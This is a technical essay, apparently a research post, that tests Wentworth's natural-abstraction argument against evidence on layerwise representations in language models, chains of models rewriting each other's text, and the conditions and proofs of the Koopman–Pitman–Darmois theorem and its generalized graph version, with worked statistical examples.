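This score dips sharply in the middle layers of Pythia. The dip deepens during training and is larger in bigger models, at least up to a billion parameters, the largest size compared. The score rises again in later layers. Information that the whole stream has lost about the prompt can't come back, so the dip must be a change in geometry, although Skean and colleagues call it an information bottleneck.

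They blur this distinction in one of their theorems, which bounds the mutual information between input and representation by an entropy that they interpret as the matrix-based score for a set of prompts. That interpretation fails when there are many more prompts than dimensions. For example, if 100,000 equally likely prompts all have different vectors, the mutual information is log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. But if each vector has 1,024 numbers, the matrix has at most 1,024 nonzero eigenvalues, so the score can't exceed log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

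The mid-depth peak also isn't universal. In four vision transformers, probe accuracy rose all the way to the final layers. A fifth, AIM, which was trained to predict the next patch of an image, had the same dip and mid-depth peak as the language models. Skean and colleagues conclude that next-step prediction causes the pattern. But Mamba also predicts the next token, and they describe its curves as flatter than Pythia's, so the architecture probably matters too.

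The survey *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes related evidence about content that different systems share. In one multilingual comparison, correlations between languages grew until about three-quarters of the way through the model and then declined. Studies comparing a model's activations with brain recordings often find the best match in middle or late-middle layers. If natural abstractions exist in these models, these results suggest looking for them well before the final layer.

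*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examines what the later layers do instead, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio of the size of each layer's output to the size of the stream it adds to was fairly steady through the first half, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. Some decline is automatic. If every layer added an unrelated vector of the same length, the stream would grow like √l and the ratio would fall from 0.16 at layer 40 to 0.11 at layer 80 (worked), but that smooth decline can't explain a sharp drop. The direction of the updates changed at the same place. After the earliest layers, most layers in the first half tended to cancel part of what was already in the stream, while layers in the second half tended to reinforce it.

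Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time and recorded how later layers' outputs changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers after it, and almost none on the processing of later tokens, except for a few layers at the top. But second-half layers mattered about as much as earlier ones for the token the model was predicting. They seem to work fairly independently of each other on the same prediction.

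The researchers also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer as though it were the last. From about the middle layer onwards, the resulting predictions moved steadily closer to the final one. Despite the resemblance, this doesn't establish the telephone theorem's convergence, in which each step changes less and less. The predictions are compared with that of the model's own last layer, so the difference has to reach zero there, however far the model is from any limit. The late layers also improve the prediction, whereas extra players in a game of telephone can never improve the message.

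Csordás and colleagues then tested whether adding layers brings a model closer to a common endpoint. They trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the shallower Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for every pair of layers. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so the middle of one model matched the middle of the other. The deeper model seems to spread similar work over more layers. The telephone theorem's limit applies to a chain that keeps its first steps and adds new ones at the end. These models don't grow that way, so there is no reason to expect deeper ones to get closer to that limit.

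Most of the Llama measurements used only ten maths problems, and linear maps can miss more complicated differences. Still, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same split between early composition and late refinement in Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) found that useful computation is similarly concentrated in protein models, where many layers only refine the final prediction.

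*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It finds that the part of a language model's loss that depends on depth falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers, probably because many similar layers average out each other's errors. The average of L independent errors has 1/L the variance of one error, so doubling the number of layers would halve this part of the loss. Wentworth's multiplying strings also rely on averaging, but there it only protects a length from copying errors, while in a network it would improve the prediction.

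### Models rewriting each other's text

The telephone theorem applies directly to a chain of language models in which each rewrites the previous model's text without seeing earlier versions.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran such chains for 50 steps with six models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B. In each chain, they instructed the model to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. For each combination of model and instruction, they started five chains from each of 20 human-written texts, giving 1,800 chains and 90,000 generated texts in total. They measured each text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

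Toxicity quickly converged to a narrow peak near zero. The spread of positivity changed little under the instruction to rephrase, and more under the looser instructions. With both Llama models, positivity scores ended up in two separate groups. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them.

To summarize these changes, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a property after 50 steps from its starting value:

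final = I + s · initial

If the same line applied to each later block of 50 steps, the property would approach I/(1 − s), which they call the attractor. They define its strength as 1 − s. As a worked example, suppose the line for length were 300 + 0.4 × initial length. The attractor would be 300/0.6 = 500 characters, and a text of 2,000 characters would shrink to 1,100 after 50 steps and 740 after 100.

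All 72 combinations of model, instruction and property had an attractor in this sense. This is a fairly weak finding, because any slope between −1 and 1 counts, and even ordinary regression towards the mean produces such a slope. The attractors are also extrapolated beyond the 50 steps. As a check, the researchers estimated attractors from the first ten steps and compared them by eye with the texts at step 50. The differences in strength are more informative. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties, and attraction was strongest for continuing a text and weakest for rephrasing it.

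An attractor is nearly the opposite of a deterministic constraint. If every chain ends with a toxicity near zero, the final toxicity carries almost no information about the original text. A conserved property would have a slope of 1 and no scatter. A search for abstractions in these chains should therefore focus on properties that still differ between chains, such as positivity under careful rephrasing. The two positivity groups in the Llama chains could carry up to one bit about the starting text, but only if that text, rather than chance, determines which group a chain ends up in.

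The slope also doesn't measure mutual information. If a chain shrank every score to exactly a tenth of its original value, the strength would be 0.9, but multiplying by ten would recover the original score. A chain can also preserve information that the four scores don't measure, such as a character's name.

The best match for the theorem's limit comes from *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025). Several models paraphrased human-written texts 15 times in a row, and the results tended to settle into short cycles. In a cycle of two, the model turns version A into version B and then B back into A. Which cycle the text has entered is then a deterministic constraint, as it is when a model always picks the most probable token. Changing the sampling settings, or alternating between prompts or models, disrupted the cycles only slightly. But 15 rounds can't show that the cycles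 last forever, and with random sampling a chain might eventually leave its cycle. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) studies a similar convergence when models repeatedly rewrite programs.

Instructions strongly affect how fast a chain loses its content. In the translation chains of *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), longer chains distorted texts more, and adding languages or models often made the distortion worse, while stricter prompts and control of the sampling temperature reduced it. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reruns an earlier experiment in which agents passed along a rumour, but removes the original instructions to be accurate. Without them, the message's similarity to the original fell significantly faster, so the earlier fidelity was partly due to the prompt.

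Some chains fail long before fifty steps. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Ao et al., 2026) derives limits on mutual information for tasks that pass through several agents, and reports that accuracy collapsed within five stages. By then the chain has lost, or made unusable, the information the task needed, though the text may still carry other information about its source.

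## Checking the conditions of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem

gKPD, the second step in Wentworth's argument, doesn't need independent, identically distributed data. But it relies on the same notion of summary dimension as the classical theorem, so most of that theorem's other weak points matter for it too.

Dudley (2013), in *Exponential families*, traces the classical result to Ronald Fisher, whose version needed extra conditions to be true. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), Georges Darmois published a version in 1935, about a year before Pitman and Koopman.

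### The theorem and its proof

Take n independent observations from the same distribution, which belongs to a family with parameter θ. Dudley's version of KPD makes three further assumptions:

1. The observations lie in a connected open region, such as an interval, and every density in the family is positive throughout it.
2. The densities are continuous, with continuous and bounded first derivatives in x.
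3. There is a sufficient statistic T with k real components, where k is less than n. T is continuous, and it is sufficient at every possible sample, not just at almost all of them.

The family is then exponential, with at most k data functions. A single sample size n is enough, so the theorem doesn't require unlimited data, and θ doesn't have to be a number. The original proofs were more restrictive, since Pitman and Koopman assumed densities differentiable in both the data and the parameter, as *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971) points out.

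The full proof is long, but a short argument covers smooth densities on an interval. Choose a reference value θ₀ and define

φ_θ(x) = log( P(x | θ) / P(x | θ₀) )

The observations are independent, so the log-likelihood ratio for the whole sample is the sum φ_θ(x₁) + … + φ_θ(xₙ). Because T is sufficient, it determines this sum for every θ.

Now suppose k data functions were not enough. Then there would be k + 1 parameter values whose functions φ are linearly independent, even after adding constants to them. On an interval, only constants have zero slope everywhere, so the slopes of these functions are also linearly independent. So there are k + 1 data points at which the matrix of slopes, with one row per parameter value and one column per point, has a nonzero determinant.

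Hold any other observations fixed and vary these k + 1. By the inverse function theorem, different samples near these points give different values for the k + 1 sums. But T determines all the sums, so T must also differ between these samples. T would then be a continuous one-to-one map from a region of k + 1 dimensions into a space of k dimensions, and topology rules out such a map. So k data functions are enough after all:

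φ_θ(x) = f₁(θ)·g₁(x) + … + f_k(θ)·g_k(x) + c(θ)

Taking the exponential of both sides gives the exponential family, with P(x | θ₀) as the baseline.

### The exponential form as a low-rank table

The last formula is a statement about the rank of a table. Give the table one row for each θ and one column for each x, and enter

D(x, θ) = φ_θ(x) − φ_θ(x₀)

where x₀ is a fixed reference point. Subtracting φ_θ(x₀) removes c(θ). In an exponential family with k data functions, every row is then a weighted sum of the same k rows, so the rank is at most k. Dudley defines the order of a family as the smallest possible number of data functions, and shows that it doesn't depend on how one writes the family down.

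A two-by-two table is enough to separate two familiar cases (worked). For a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, taking zero for both reference values gives D(x, θ) = xθ. The Cauchy distribution has a similar bell shape but much heavier tails. Its density is 1/(π(1 + (x − θ)²)), so

D(x, θ) = ln(1 + x²) + ln(1 + θ²) − ln(1 + (x − θ)²)

| | x = −1 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, θ = −1 | 1 | −1 |
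| Normal, θ = 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Cauchy, θ = −1 | 1.386 | −0.223 |
| Cauchy, θ = 1 | −0.223 | 1.386 |

One data function can produce both normal rows because they are multiples of each other. The Cauchy rows are not, so the Cauchy family needs at least two data functions, and in fact no finite number is enough. The slope of the Cauchy log-density, −2(x − θ)/(1 + (x − θ)²), becomes infinite at the complex numbers x = θ ± i. The slopes for other centres become infinite at other points, so no finite weighted sum of them can equal this one. By KPD, the Cauchy family therefore has no continuous exact summary smaller than the sample, at any sample size.

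Most language models produce a low-rank table by design. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of its final vector with a learned vector for that token. If θ is the prompt and x is the next token, the rank of D can't exceed the model's width. For Llama-3.1-8B, the width is 4,096 and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. This exponential form comes from the output layer regardless of the training data, so it isn't evidence for KPD.

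### Fixed support

The support of a distribution is the set of values it allows. KPD fails if the support changes with the parameter, as it does for the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to θ. Suppose the data are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. The likelihood is 1/θ³ for θ above 0.9 and zero for θ below 0.9. It depends only on the maximum and the sample size, so one number, the maximum, is a sufficient statistic however large the sample is. But the family isn't exponential, because exp(f(θ)·g(x)) is never zero.

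The common-support condition is easy to overlook. Harold Jeffreys stated the theorem without it in *Theory of Probability*, as *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* notes, although he had already discussed the uniform distribution. *A New Look at the Classical Estimation Problem* (2026) includes the condition in its statement of the theorem.

The two steps of Wentworth's argument conflict. Let θ be the state of the sealed gas at noon and X its state at midnight. If the gas conserves energy exactly, any midnight state with a different energy has probability zero. The exact deterministic constraint from the telephone theorem therefore makes the support of X depend on θ, which violates a condition of KPD. Physicists usually avoid the problem by letting the gas exchange heat with its surroundings. Its energy then fluctuates slightly, every arrangement of molecules has nonzero probability,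 and the Boltzmann distribution applies. For a large system the two descriptions agree on most quantities of interest, but the exponential form comes from the description in which the constraint is only approximate.

### Continuous summaries

Without continuity, the number of components in a summary doesn't limit how much information it can hold. Dudley illustrates this with two numbers between 0 and 1. Alternating the decimal digits of 0.12 and 0.34 gives 0.1324, from which we can recover both originals. The same method can encode a million measurements in one real number. Apart from some ambiguities, such as 0.0999… = 0.1, every data set therefore has a one-component sufficient statistic.

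Even continuity isn't enough if sufficiency may fail on a negligible set of samples. Dudley cites a 1964 result by Denny that some continuous functions map m numbers to a single number and are still one-to-one almost everywhere. The third assumption therefore requires sufficiency at every sample.

The data must also lie in a connected region. In another of Dudley's examples, each observation falls either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. One parameter, λ, is the probability of the lower interval, and another, θ, tilts the density within both intervals. With two observations, the sum x₁ + x₂ is sufficient for both parameters. It lies between 0 and 2, between 2 and 4, or between 4 and 6, depending on how many observations fell in the upper interval, and its position within that range gives the other statistic needed. One continuous number therefore encodes two statistics, and the family has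 order 2 instead of 1. With more gaps, a single sum can encode any number of statistics.

Researchers ran into the same problem when they designed neural networks for unordered sets. A popular design, Deep Sets, applies one function φ to each element, adds the results and applies a second function ρ to the total:

f(X) = ρ( φ(x₁) + … + φ(x_M) )

If the possible elements can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, φ can send element number c to 4⁻ᶜ. The sum of these values then identifies the whole set, so a single number is enough for any f. But *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs et al., 2019) showed that for some functions on sets of rational numbers, every such φ is discontinuous at every point, so a neural network can't represent it.

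They proved that, with continuous φ and ρ, M components in the total are necessary and sufficient to represent every continuous function of a set of M numbers. Even representing the maximum alone requires M components. If the maximum of every set of up to M numbers can be computed from the total, one can subtract φ of the maximum, compute the next largest element from what remains, and continue until the whole set is known. A total with fewer than M components would then be a continuous one-to-one map from M dimensions into fewer, which is impossible for the same reason as in the proof of KPD.

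The maximum is also the sufficient statistic for the uniform distribution. It is a single continuous number, but no fixed number of sums of continuous functions of the data points can produce it for sets of every size. Under the KPD theorem, a small summary must take the form of such sums. The uniform distribution is an exception only because its support depends on its parameter.

Approximating the maximum is much easier. For 1,000 positive numbers, the hundredth root of the sum of their hundredth powers overstates the maximum by at most a factor of 1,000^0.01 ≈ 1.07. But Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021) proved in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* that for some functions made of flat pieces, a model with even one component too few has a worst-case error no better than that of a model that always outputs zero.

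These are worst cases, and ordinary data can need less. In their 2019 experiment, Wagstaff and colleagues trained networks to predict the median of a set, averaging over 500 runs for each setting. Adding components reduced the error up to a critical number, beyond which it made no difference. That number grew roughly in proportion to the size of the set but stayed below it. They attribute this to the networks learning to estimate the median for the training distributions, which takes less information than computing it for any possible set.

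### Enough parameter values

The exponential form is a weak restriction when θ can take only a few values. Let P₀, …, P_{m−1} be any m distributions with the same support, and define gⱼ(x) = log( Pⱼ(x)/P₀(x) ). Then Pⱼ(x) = P₀(x)·exp(gⱼ(x)), so the m distributions form an exponential family with at most m − 1 data functions. One of the table's m rows is the reference row of zeros, so the table's rank can't exceed m − 1.

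Even the Cauchy distribution has a small exact summary under this restriction. If its centre is known to be either 0 or 1, the only data function needed is

g(x) = ln(1 + x²) − ln(1 + (x − 1)²)

The sum of g over the sample is a sufficient statistic at every sample size. The rank is infinite only when the centre can take infinitely many values.

Many concepts that interpretability researchers study have few values. One number, the log-likelihood ratio, contains all the information in a text about whether it is in English or French, and at most nine numbers do the same for which of ten digits an image shows. Fitting an exponential family with nine data functions to the ten digit classes reveals nothing about the images, because nine functions are always enough if the class distributions have the same support. The functions gⱼ can also be arbitrarily complicated, and computing them may take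 the whole network. The exponential-family form becomes informative when there are far fewer data functions than concept values, for example 20 functions for 10,000 values.

### Independent data

Without independence, the log-likelihood no longer splits into a sum over observations, and a model can have a small exact summary without being exponential. The Student distribution with three degrees of freedom gives a simple example. Like the Cauchy, it has heavier tails than the normal distribution. For n independent observations with centre μ and scale σ, its density is proportional to

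σ⁻ⁿ · Πᵢ [ 1 + (xᵢ − μ)²/(3σ²) ]⁻²

This family isn't exponential, and an exact summary needs the whole sample. Now suppose instead that one random scale applies to the entire data set, and that the observations are independent normal draws given that scale. For a suitable distribution of the scale, each observation still follows the same Student distribution, but the joint density is proportional to

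σ⁻ⁿ · [ 1 + Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)²/(3σ²) ]^(−(n + 3)/2)

Expanding the square shows that the data enter only through Σxᵢ and Σxᵢ². These two sums are sufficient for every n, although the density is still a power law instead of an exponential.

In a worked example of the difference, the samples {1, 1, 4} and {0, 3, 3} both have a sum of 6 and a sum of squares of 18. Under the independent model with σ = 1, the first sample is 3.3 times as likely with a centre of 1 as with a centre of 3, and the second is 3.3 times as likely with a centre of 3 as with a centre of 1. Under the shared-scale model, each sample is equally likely with either centre.

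The shared-scale model is exchangeable, which means that reordering the observations doesn't change their joint probability. The essay *KPD is a weak obstruction* constructs a whole class of such models. It starts from the maximum-entropy derivation of exponential families, replaces entropy with other measures from a class called f-divergences, and obtains densities of the form

P(D | λ) = q(D) · G( λ·T(D) + ν )

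Here D is the whole data set, q is a baseline, ν normalizes the result and G depends on the chosen measure. T(D) is sufficient for λ because λ interacts with the data only through T(D). If T is a sum over observations and G is the exponential function, G turns the sum into a product, and the observations are independent if they are independent under the baseline. Other choices of G give power laws and leave the observations dependent. In these models every observation generally depends directly on every other, so gKPD, which requires a sparse dependence graph, doesn't cover them either.

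The essay also overstates the role of symmetry, arguing that it alone can give small summaries, "apparently without any restrictions on model family". If order doesn't matter, n numbers are equivalent to their first n power sums, Σx, Σx², …, Σxⁿ, so the summary is as large as the data. The essay gets a smaller summary by assuming that the inference depends on only the first few power sums, which restricts the model. KPD determines which models satisfy this assumption when the data are independent and KPD's other conditions hold.

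Part of the disagreement is about the meaning of sufficiency. The essay calls T(D) sufficient for a proposition A, such as "this sensory input contains a cat", if P(A | D) = P(A | T(D)). This can hold for one prior and fail for another. For instance, if the prior allows only two possible centres for a Cauchy distribution, a single number is sufficient. *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) uses a stricter Bayesian definition, in which T must give the correct posterior for every prior. For a parameter with finitely many dimensions, this is equivalent to the classical definition, so switching from the classical definition to this one doesn't by itself avoid KPD.

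Gayen and Kumar (2022), in *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators for Power-Law Distributions*, change the definition while keeping the data independent. They choose some other function L(x; θ) to maximize in place of the log-likelihood. T is sufficient relative to L if, whenever two samples have the same T, the difference between their values of L doesn't depend on θ. One of their choices, the Jones et al. likelihood, averages a power of the density over the data:

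L(x; θ) = (1/(α − 1)) · log( (1/n) Σᵢ P(xᵢ | θ)^(α − 1) ) − (a term in θ alone)

With α = 1/2, the power is −1/2, which turns each factor [1 + (x − μ)²/(3σ²)]⁻² of the Student density into a quadratic in x, so Σxᵢ and Σxᵢ² are sufficient relative to L. More generally, Gayen and Kumar identify the power-law families that have summaries of fixed size under this likelihood and a related one.

Their summaries contain everything a particular estimator uses, but may not contain all the information in the data about θ. The estimator gives the same result for {1, 1, 4} and {0, 3, 3}, even though the two samples have different ordinary likelihoods under a model of independent Student data. Conversely, the total is sufficient in the ordinary sense for binomial data, but Gayen and Kumar show that it isn't enough for an estimator based on a different likelihood. An interpretability researcher who finds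 a fixed summary therefore needs to say whether it preserves the posterior or only one chosen estimate.

### Exact and approximate summaries

*Sufficient statistic paradox* quotes the statistician Persi Diaconis, who saw a paradox in KPD. Statistics is useful only if it can reduce masses of data to a few numbers, but the theorem seems to make this impossible unless nature follows "highly specialized laws which no one really believes". He suggested resolving the paradox by letting the summary grow with the data, or by letting it keep approximately, rather than exactly, all the information.

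The Cauchy distribution shows how much the second option gains. Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine a parameter. For one observation it is i = E[s²], where s is the score, the derivative of log P(x | θ) with respect to θ. In large samples, the best achievable variance for an estimate is about 1/(n·i). For the Cauchy centre (worked),

i = E[ 4u²/(1 + u²)² ] = 1/2, with u = x − θ

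so the best variance is 2/n. The variance of a sample median is about 1/(4n·P(θ | θ)²), where P(θ | θ) is the density at the centre. That density is 1/π, so the variance is π²/(4n) ≈ 2.47/n. The ratio of the two variances is 8/π² ≈ 0.81. A single number, the median, therefore keeps about 81% of the Fisher information, although no exact summary is smaller than the sample. The choice of number matters, since the mean of any number of Cauchy observations is no more accurate than one observation.

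The maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the data most probable, does even better. Efron (1975), in *Defining the Curvature of a Statistical Problem*, introduced a measure of how far a one-parameter family is from being exponential. He describes exponential families as straight lines through the space of all distributions. Along such a line, the score is always a multiple of the same data function, plus a constant. In other families the data function changes as θ moves, and the curvature γ measures how fast:

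γ² = (variance of s′ that a linear function of s cannot predict) / i²

Here s′ is the derivative of the score with respect to θ. For a normal distribution with known variance, s′ is constant, so γ² is zero. For the Cauchy family, s′ is uncorrelated with s and has variance 7/8 − 1/4 = 5/8, so γ² = (5/8)/(1/4) = 2.5 (worked).

In large samples, the maximum-likelihood estimate loses about as much information as γ² observations contain. For the Cauchy centre this is 2.5 observations whatever the sample size, or 0.25% of a sample of 1,000. Amari (1982), in *Differential Geometry of Curved Exponential Families*, split this kind of loss into two non-negative terms, one from the curvature of the family and one from the choice of estimator. The second term is zero for maximum likelihood.

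A single estimate can summarize a small sample much less well. If two Cauchy observations are −3 and 3, the likelihood has two equal peaks, at about −2.83 and 2.83, and is 2.8 times as high there as at the median, 0 (calculated here), a shape that no single estimate conveys. *Curvature and inference for maximum likelihood estimates* (Efron, 2018) extends the theory to families with several parameters. It describes a "region of stability" for the data that share one estimate. Outside that region, the estimate is not even a local maximum of the likelihood.

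A few more numbers recover nearly the whole likelihood if the centre θ lies in a limited range (worked). For θ between −1 and 1, the Cauchy log-density can be expanded in Chebyshev polynomials of θ, which are a standard way to approximate functions on an interval. After a baseline that doesn't involve θ, the mth term is a polynomial in θ times a function of x, of size at most 4/(m · 2.414ᵐ). The terms after the tenth add up to less than 0.00004 for every x. Keeping only the first ten gives an exponential form with ten data functions, so ten sums over a sample of 1,000 determine the log-likelihood to within 0.04 throughout the range, apart from a term that doesn't depend on θ. If the centre can lie anywhere between −10 and 10, the same accuracy takes about ninety terms.

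So the exponential form can be a good approximation even where KPD rules out an exact one. But the number of features it needs depends on the range of θ, the sample size and the tolerated error, and can be larger than the number of components in a useful summary. For example, a single estimate of the Cauchy centre keeps nearly all the Fisher information about it, but reproducing the likelihood this closely takes ten or ninety features, depending on the case.

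Hayashi and Tan (2016), in *Minimum Rates of Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, measure the size of a summary in bits instead of components. They ask how long a code must be for someone to reproduce the distribution of the n observations from the code alone. For data with k possible values, the exact summary is the list of counts, which has d = k − 1 free components and takes about d·log n bits. If a small error is acceptable, (d/2)·log n bits are enough, up to a constant.

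Because of sampling error, n observations determine a parameter only to within about 1/√n, so storing the estimate on a grid with that spacing is enough and saves bits. For example, the number of heads in a million coin flips has 1,000,001 possible values and takes 19.9 bits to store. A grid with steps of 1/1,000 has about 1,000 points and takes 10 bits. A finer grid with the same scaling reduces the error but takes a few more bits.

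Hayashi and Tan's result covers exponential and non-exponential families that meet fairly weak smoothness conditions and have a bounded parameter range. For these families, the error in total variation can go to zero as n grows. For exponential families, Hayashi and Tan prove the same when the error is a KL divergence, which is a stricter requirement. They also show that codes with a rate below d/2 can't work even if a large fixed error is allowed. A smooth family therefore has a short approximate summary whether or not it is exponential, so a short summary alone is not evidence that a family is exponential.

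### Tokens, images and floating-point numbers

To apply KPD to a network's data, we must first decide what counts as one observation. If θ is a concept, such as the topic of a text or the object in a photograph, the natural observations are the tokens of one prompt, the pixels of one image or the activations in one layer. For these observations, the conditions fail as follows.

| Condition | Tokens | Pixels | Activations |
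|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and identically distributed | No, because order and context matter | No, because neighbouring pixels are related | No, because units have different roles and share inputs |
| Connected range of values | No, because tokens are separate symbols | No, usually 256 levels per colour | No, although the gaps are often small |
| Same support for every θ | Not if some tokens are impossible for some values of θ | Usually needs camera noise | Not if θ is the prompt and the network is noiseless |

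Even exchangeability, which is weaker than independence, fails for images. A comment on *KPD is a weak obstruction* points out that shuffling the pixels destroys the evidence that a picture contains a cat. Shuffling the words in "the dog bit the man" has a similar effect on its meaning.

Treating a whole image as a single observation avoids the dependence between pixels, but then n = 1. KPD requires k to be less than n, not the total number of measurements, so it gives no information about one image, however many pixels it has. Dudley shows that k = n is not enough. If each observation has r coordinates and the densities depend only on the first, the n first coordinates are a sufficient statistic, much smaller than the full n × r numbers, but the family need not be exponential.

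With many images or documents in random order, independence is a more reasonable approximation. But θ must then be something they all share, such as the distribution the whole training set came from. The summary would describe the data set, as a trained model's weights might, rather than the concept in one image. If the summary consisted of all the weights, there would also have to be fewer weights than documents.

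For tokens, "dimension" has no useful meaning, because one integer can encode an entire prompt. Suppose we ignore order and treat tokens as independent draws from a vocabulary of 128,000. If every token has a nonzero probability, the family is already exponential, with 127,999 independent counts, so KPD adds nothing. For a prompt of 4,000 tokens, Hayashi and Tan's formula gives (127,999/2) · log₂ 4,000 ≈ 766,000 bits (worked), whereas listing the tokens takes about 68,000. The formula doesn't apply here because it requires the number of tokens to be large compared with the number of parameters, and it is much smaller.

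Floating-point numbers are also discrete. A 16-bit format has at most 65,536 values, so one could in principle list every possible activation vector. Wagstaff and colleagues warn against ignoring continuity in neural networks for this reason. Calculations with limited precision usually give sensible results because the functions involved are continuous, so a small rounding error in the input causes only a small error in the output. A packed summary doesn't have this property. If a 16-bit integer stores two 8-bit numbers a and b as 256a + b, rounding it to the nearest multiple of 256 erases b. For activations, a researcher should therefore replace the dimension D with the number of bits that a summary holds at a stated precision, and check how much error in the summary the later layers can tolerate.

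Whether the fixed-support condition holds also depends on precision. Let θ be the language of a prompt, and suppose that no prompt counts as both English and French. If the network gives every prompt a different vector, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved under idealized assumptions, then no English prompt shares a vector with a French one. The condition therefore fails in exact arithmetic, even if the two groups of vectors are so close that a little noise would make them overlap.

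## Checking the generalized theorem on a network's graph

gKPD drops the two conditions of KPD that tokens, pixels and activations most obviously fail, independence and identical distribution. Instead it needs a sparse graph, in which each variable depends directly on only a few others, and it lets a limited number of variables break the exponential form. For a neural network, the theorem is useful only if these exceptions leave most of the network over.

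### The three versions

Wentworth proved the result in three settings. In each, the data are continuous variables X₁, …, Xₙ, and θ has a sufficient statistic G(X) with D components.

In the independent version, the variables are independent given θ but can have different distributions. Wentworth's example is a group of scientists who estimate the same physical constants from many different experiments. All but at most D of the variables follow the exponential form, with at most D data functions.

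In the graph version, a directed graph without cycles describes the dependences. P(x | θ) is then a product of one factor P(xᵢ | x_pa(i), θ) per variable, where pa(i) stands for the parents of variable i. If E is the set of exceptions,

P(x | θ) = (1/Z(θ)) · exp( f(θ) · Σ_{i∉E} gᵢ(xᵢ, x_pa(i)) ) · Π_{i∉E} P(xᵢ | x_pa(i), θ₀) · Π_{i∈E} P(xᵢ | x_pa(i), θ)

Outside E, every factor is evaluated at a fixed reference value θ₀, and θ enters only through the dot product. The factors in E can depend on θ in any way.

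The identical version has no exceptions. It assumes that the variables are independent with the same distribution and that D is less than n. Wentworth derives it from the independent version by symmetry. Since D is less than n, at least one variable is not an exception, and swapping it with an exception leaves the distribution unchanged, so the exception must follow the exponential form too. He hoped to use other symmetries in the same way, such as shifting a Markov chain by one step. Neural networks reuse weights across positions, but swapping two words in a prompt changes its probability, so the swap argument doesn't apply to prompts.

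The summary can grow with the data. When a reader asked about summaries that grow like log n, Wentworth replied that the theorems apply whenever the summary is smaller than the data. For example, someone measuring a car's wheels, axles and cylinders will occasionally find a new kind of information and need to add a component to the summary, but this will happen less and less often.

### The proof

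The list of posterior probabilities for every θ is a sufficient statistic, and anyone who has another sufficient statistic can compute it. The posterior is therefore some function F of the sufficient statistic G(X).

The next step replaces probabilities with log-odds against the reference value θ₀. By Bayes' rule,

log( P(θ | X) / P(θ₀ | X) ) = log( P(X | θ) / P(X | θ₀) ) + log( P(θ) / P(θ₀) )

The awkward normalizer P(X) cancels. The last term doesn't involve the data, so Wentworth subtracts it. What remains on the right splits into one term per variable, because P(X | θ) is a product:

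F′(G(X)) = Σᵢ φᵢ, with φᵢ = log( P(Xᵢ | X_pa(i), θ) / P(Xᵢ | X_pa(i), θ₀) )

Here F′ is F after these changes, and each φᵢ is a vector with one entry for every θ. Wentworth's companion post *The Additive Summary Equation* examines when D numbers can determine such a sum of local terms. It assumes that F and G are differentiable, which rules out packing many measurements into the digits of one number.

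We differentiate both sides with respect to the data. The left side depends on the data only through the D components of G, so the matrix of derivatives, with a row for each θ and a column for each variable, has rank at most D everywhere. At a data point x⁰ where the rank is highest, we choose a set B of at most D variables whose columns span all the others. The columns for B depend only on B and its neighbours, which together we call N(B). A variable's neighbours are its Markov blanket, which consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents.

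If we hold N(B) fixed and change everything else, the columns for B stay the same. The rank can't rise, so every other column must stay within the span of B's columns. The sum of the φᵢ can therefore move only in the same D directions, however far the remaining variables move. Those directions become f(θ), and the distances moved along them become the sums of the gᵢ. The exceptions are the factors that involve a variable in N(B), namely those of the variables in N(B) and their children.

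Low rank is necessary for a small summary and usually sufficient. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* reports a similar-looking result for language models of up to 14 billion parameters. It rewrites a model's output for a given prompt as one linear operation per input token and finds that these operations use very few directions. However, these operations are derivatives of the output with respect to the input, whereas the derivatives in Wentworth's proof describe how the evidence about θ depends on the data.

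### A gap in the graph version

The proof shows that the sum of all the φᵢ stays within D directions when N(B) is fixed. It then assumes the same of the non-exceptional terms by themselves. This is true in the independent version, because each term involves one variable and can be changed alone. But in a graph, two neighbouring terms can contain parts that point outside those D directions and cancel in the sum.

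A chain of normal variables shows this (worked). Let the joint density be proportional to

exp( −½ Σ xᵢ² + θ Σ xᵢxᵢ₊₁ )

with θ between −½ and ½. One number, Σ xᵢxᵢ₊₁, is sufficient, so D = 1. Given the variable before it, the last variable is normal with mean θxₙ₋₁ and variance 1, so the log of the last factor is

−½xₙ² + θxₙ₋₁xₙ − ½θ²xₙ₋₁²

plus a constant. This factor needs two data functions, with coefficients θ and θ². The factor before it contains the same θ² term with the opposite sign, so the term disappears from the whole. If one of these two factors is an exception and the other isn't, the θ² term stays behind in the part that should have only one data function.

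In this example, one could declare that there are no exceptions, but this doesn't always work. If the density also has a factor cosh(θxⱼ) for one variable in the middle of a long chain, D is 2, and no small set of exceptions makes the formula above correct.

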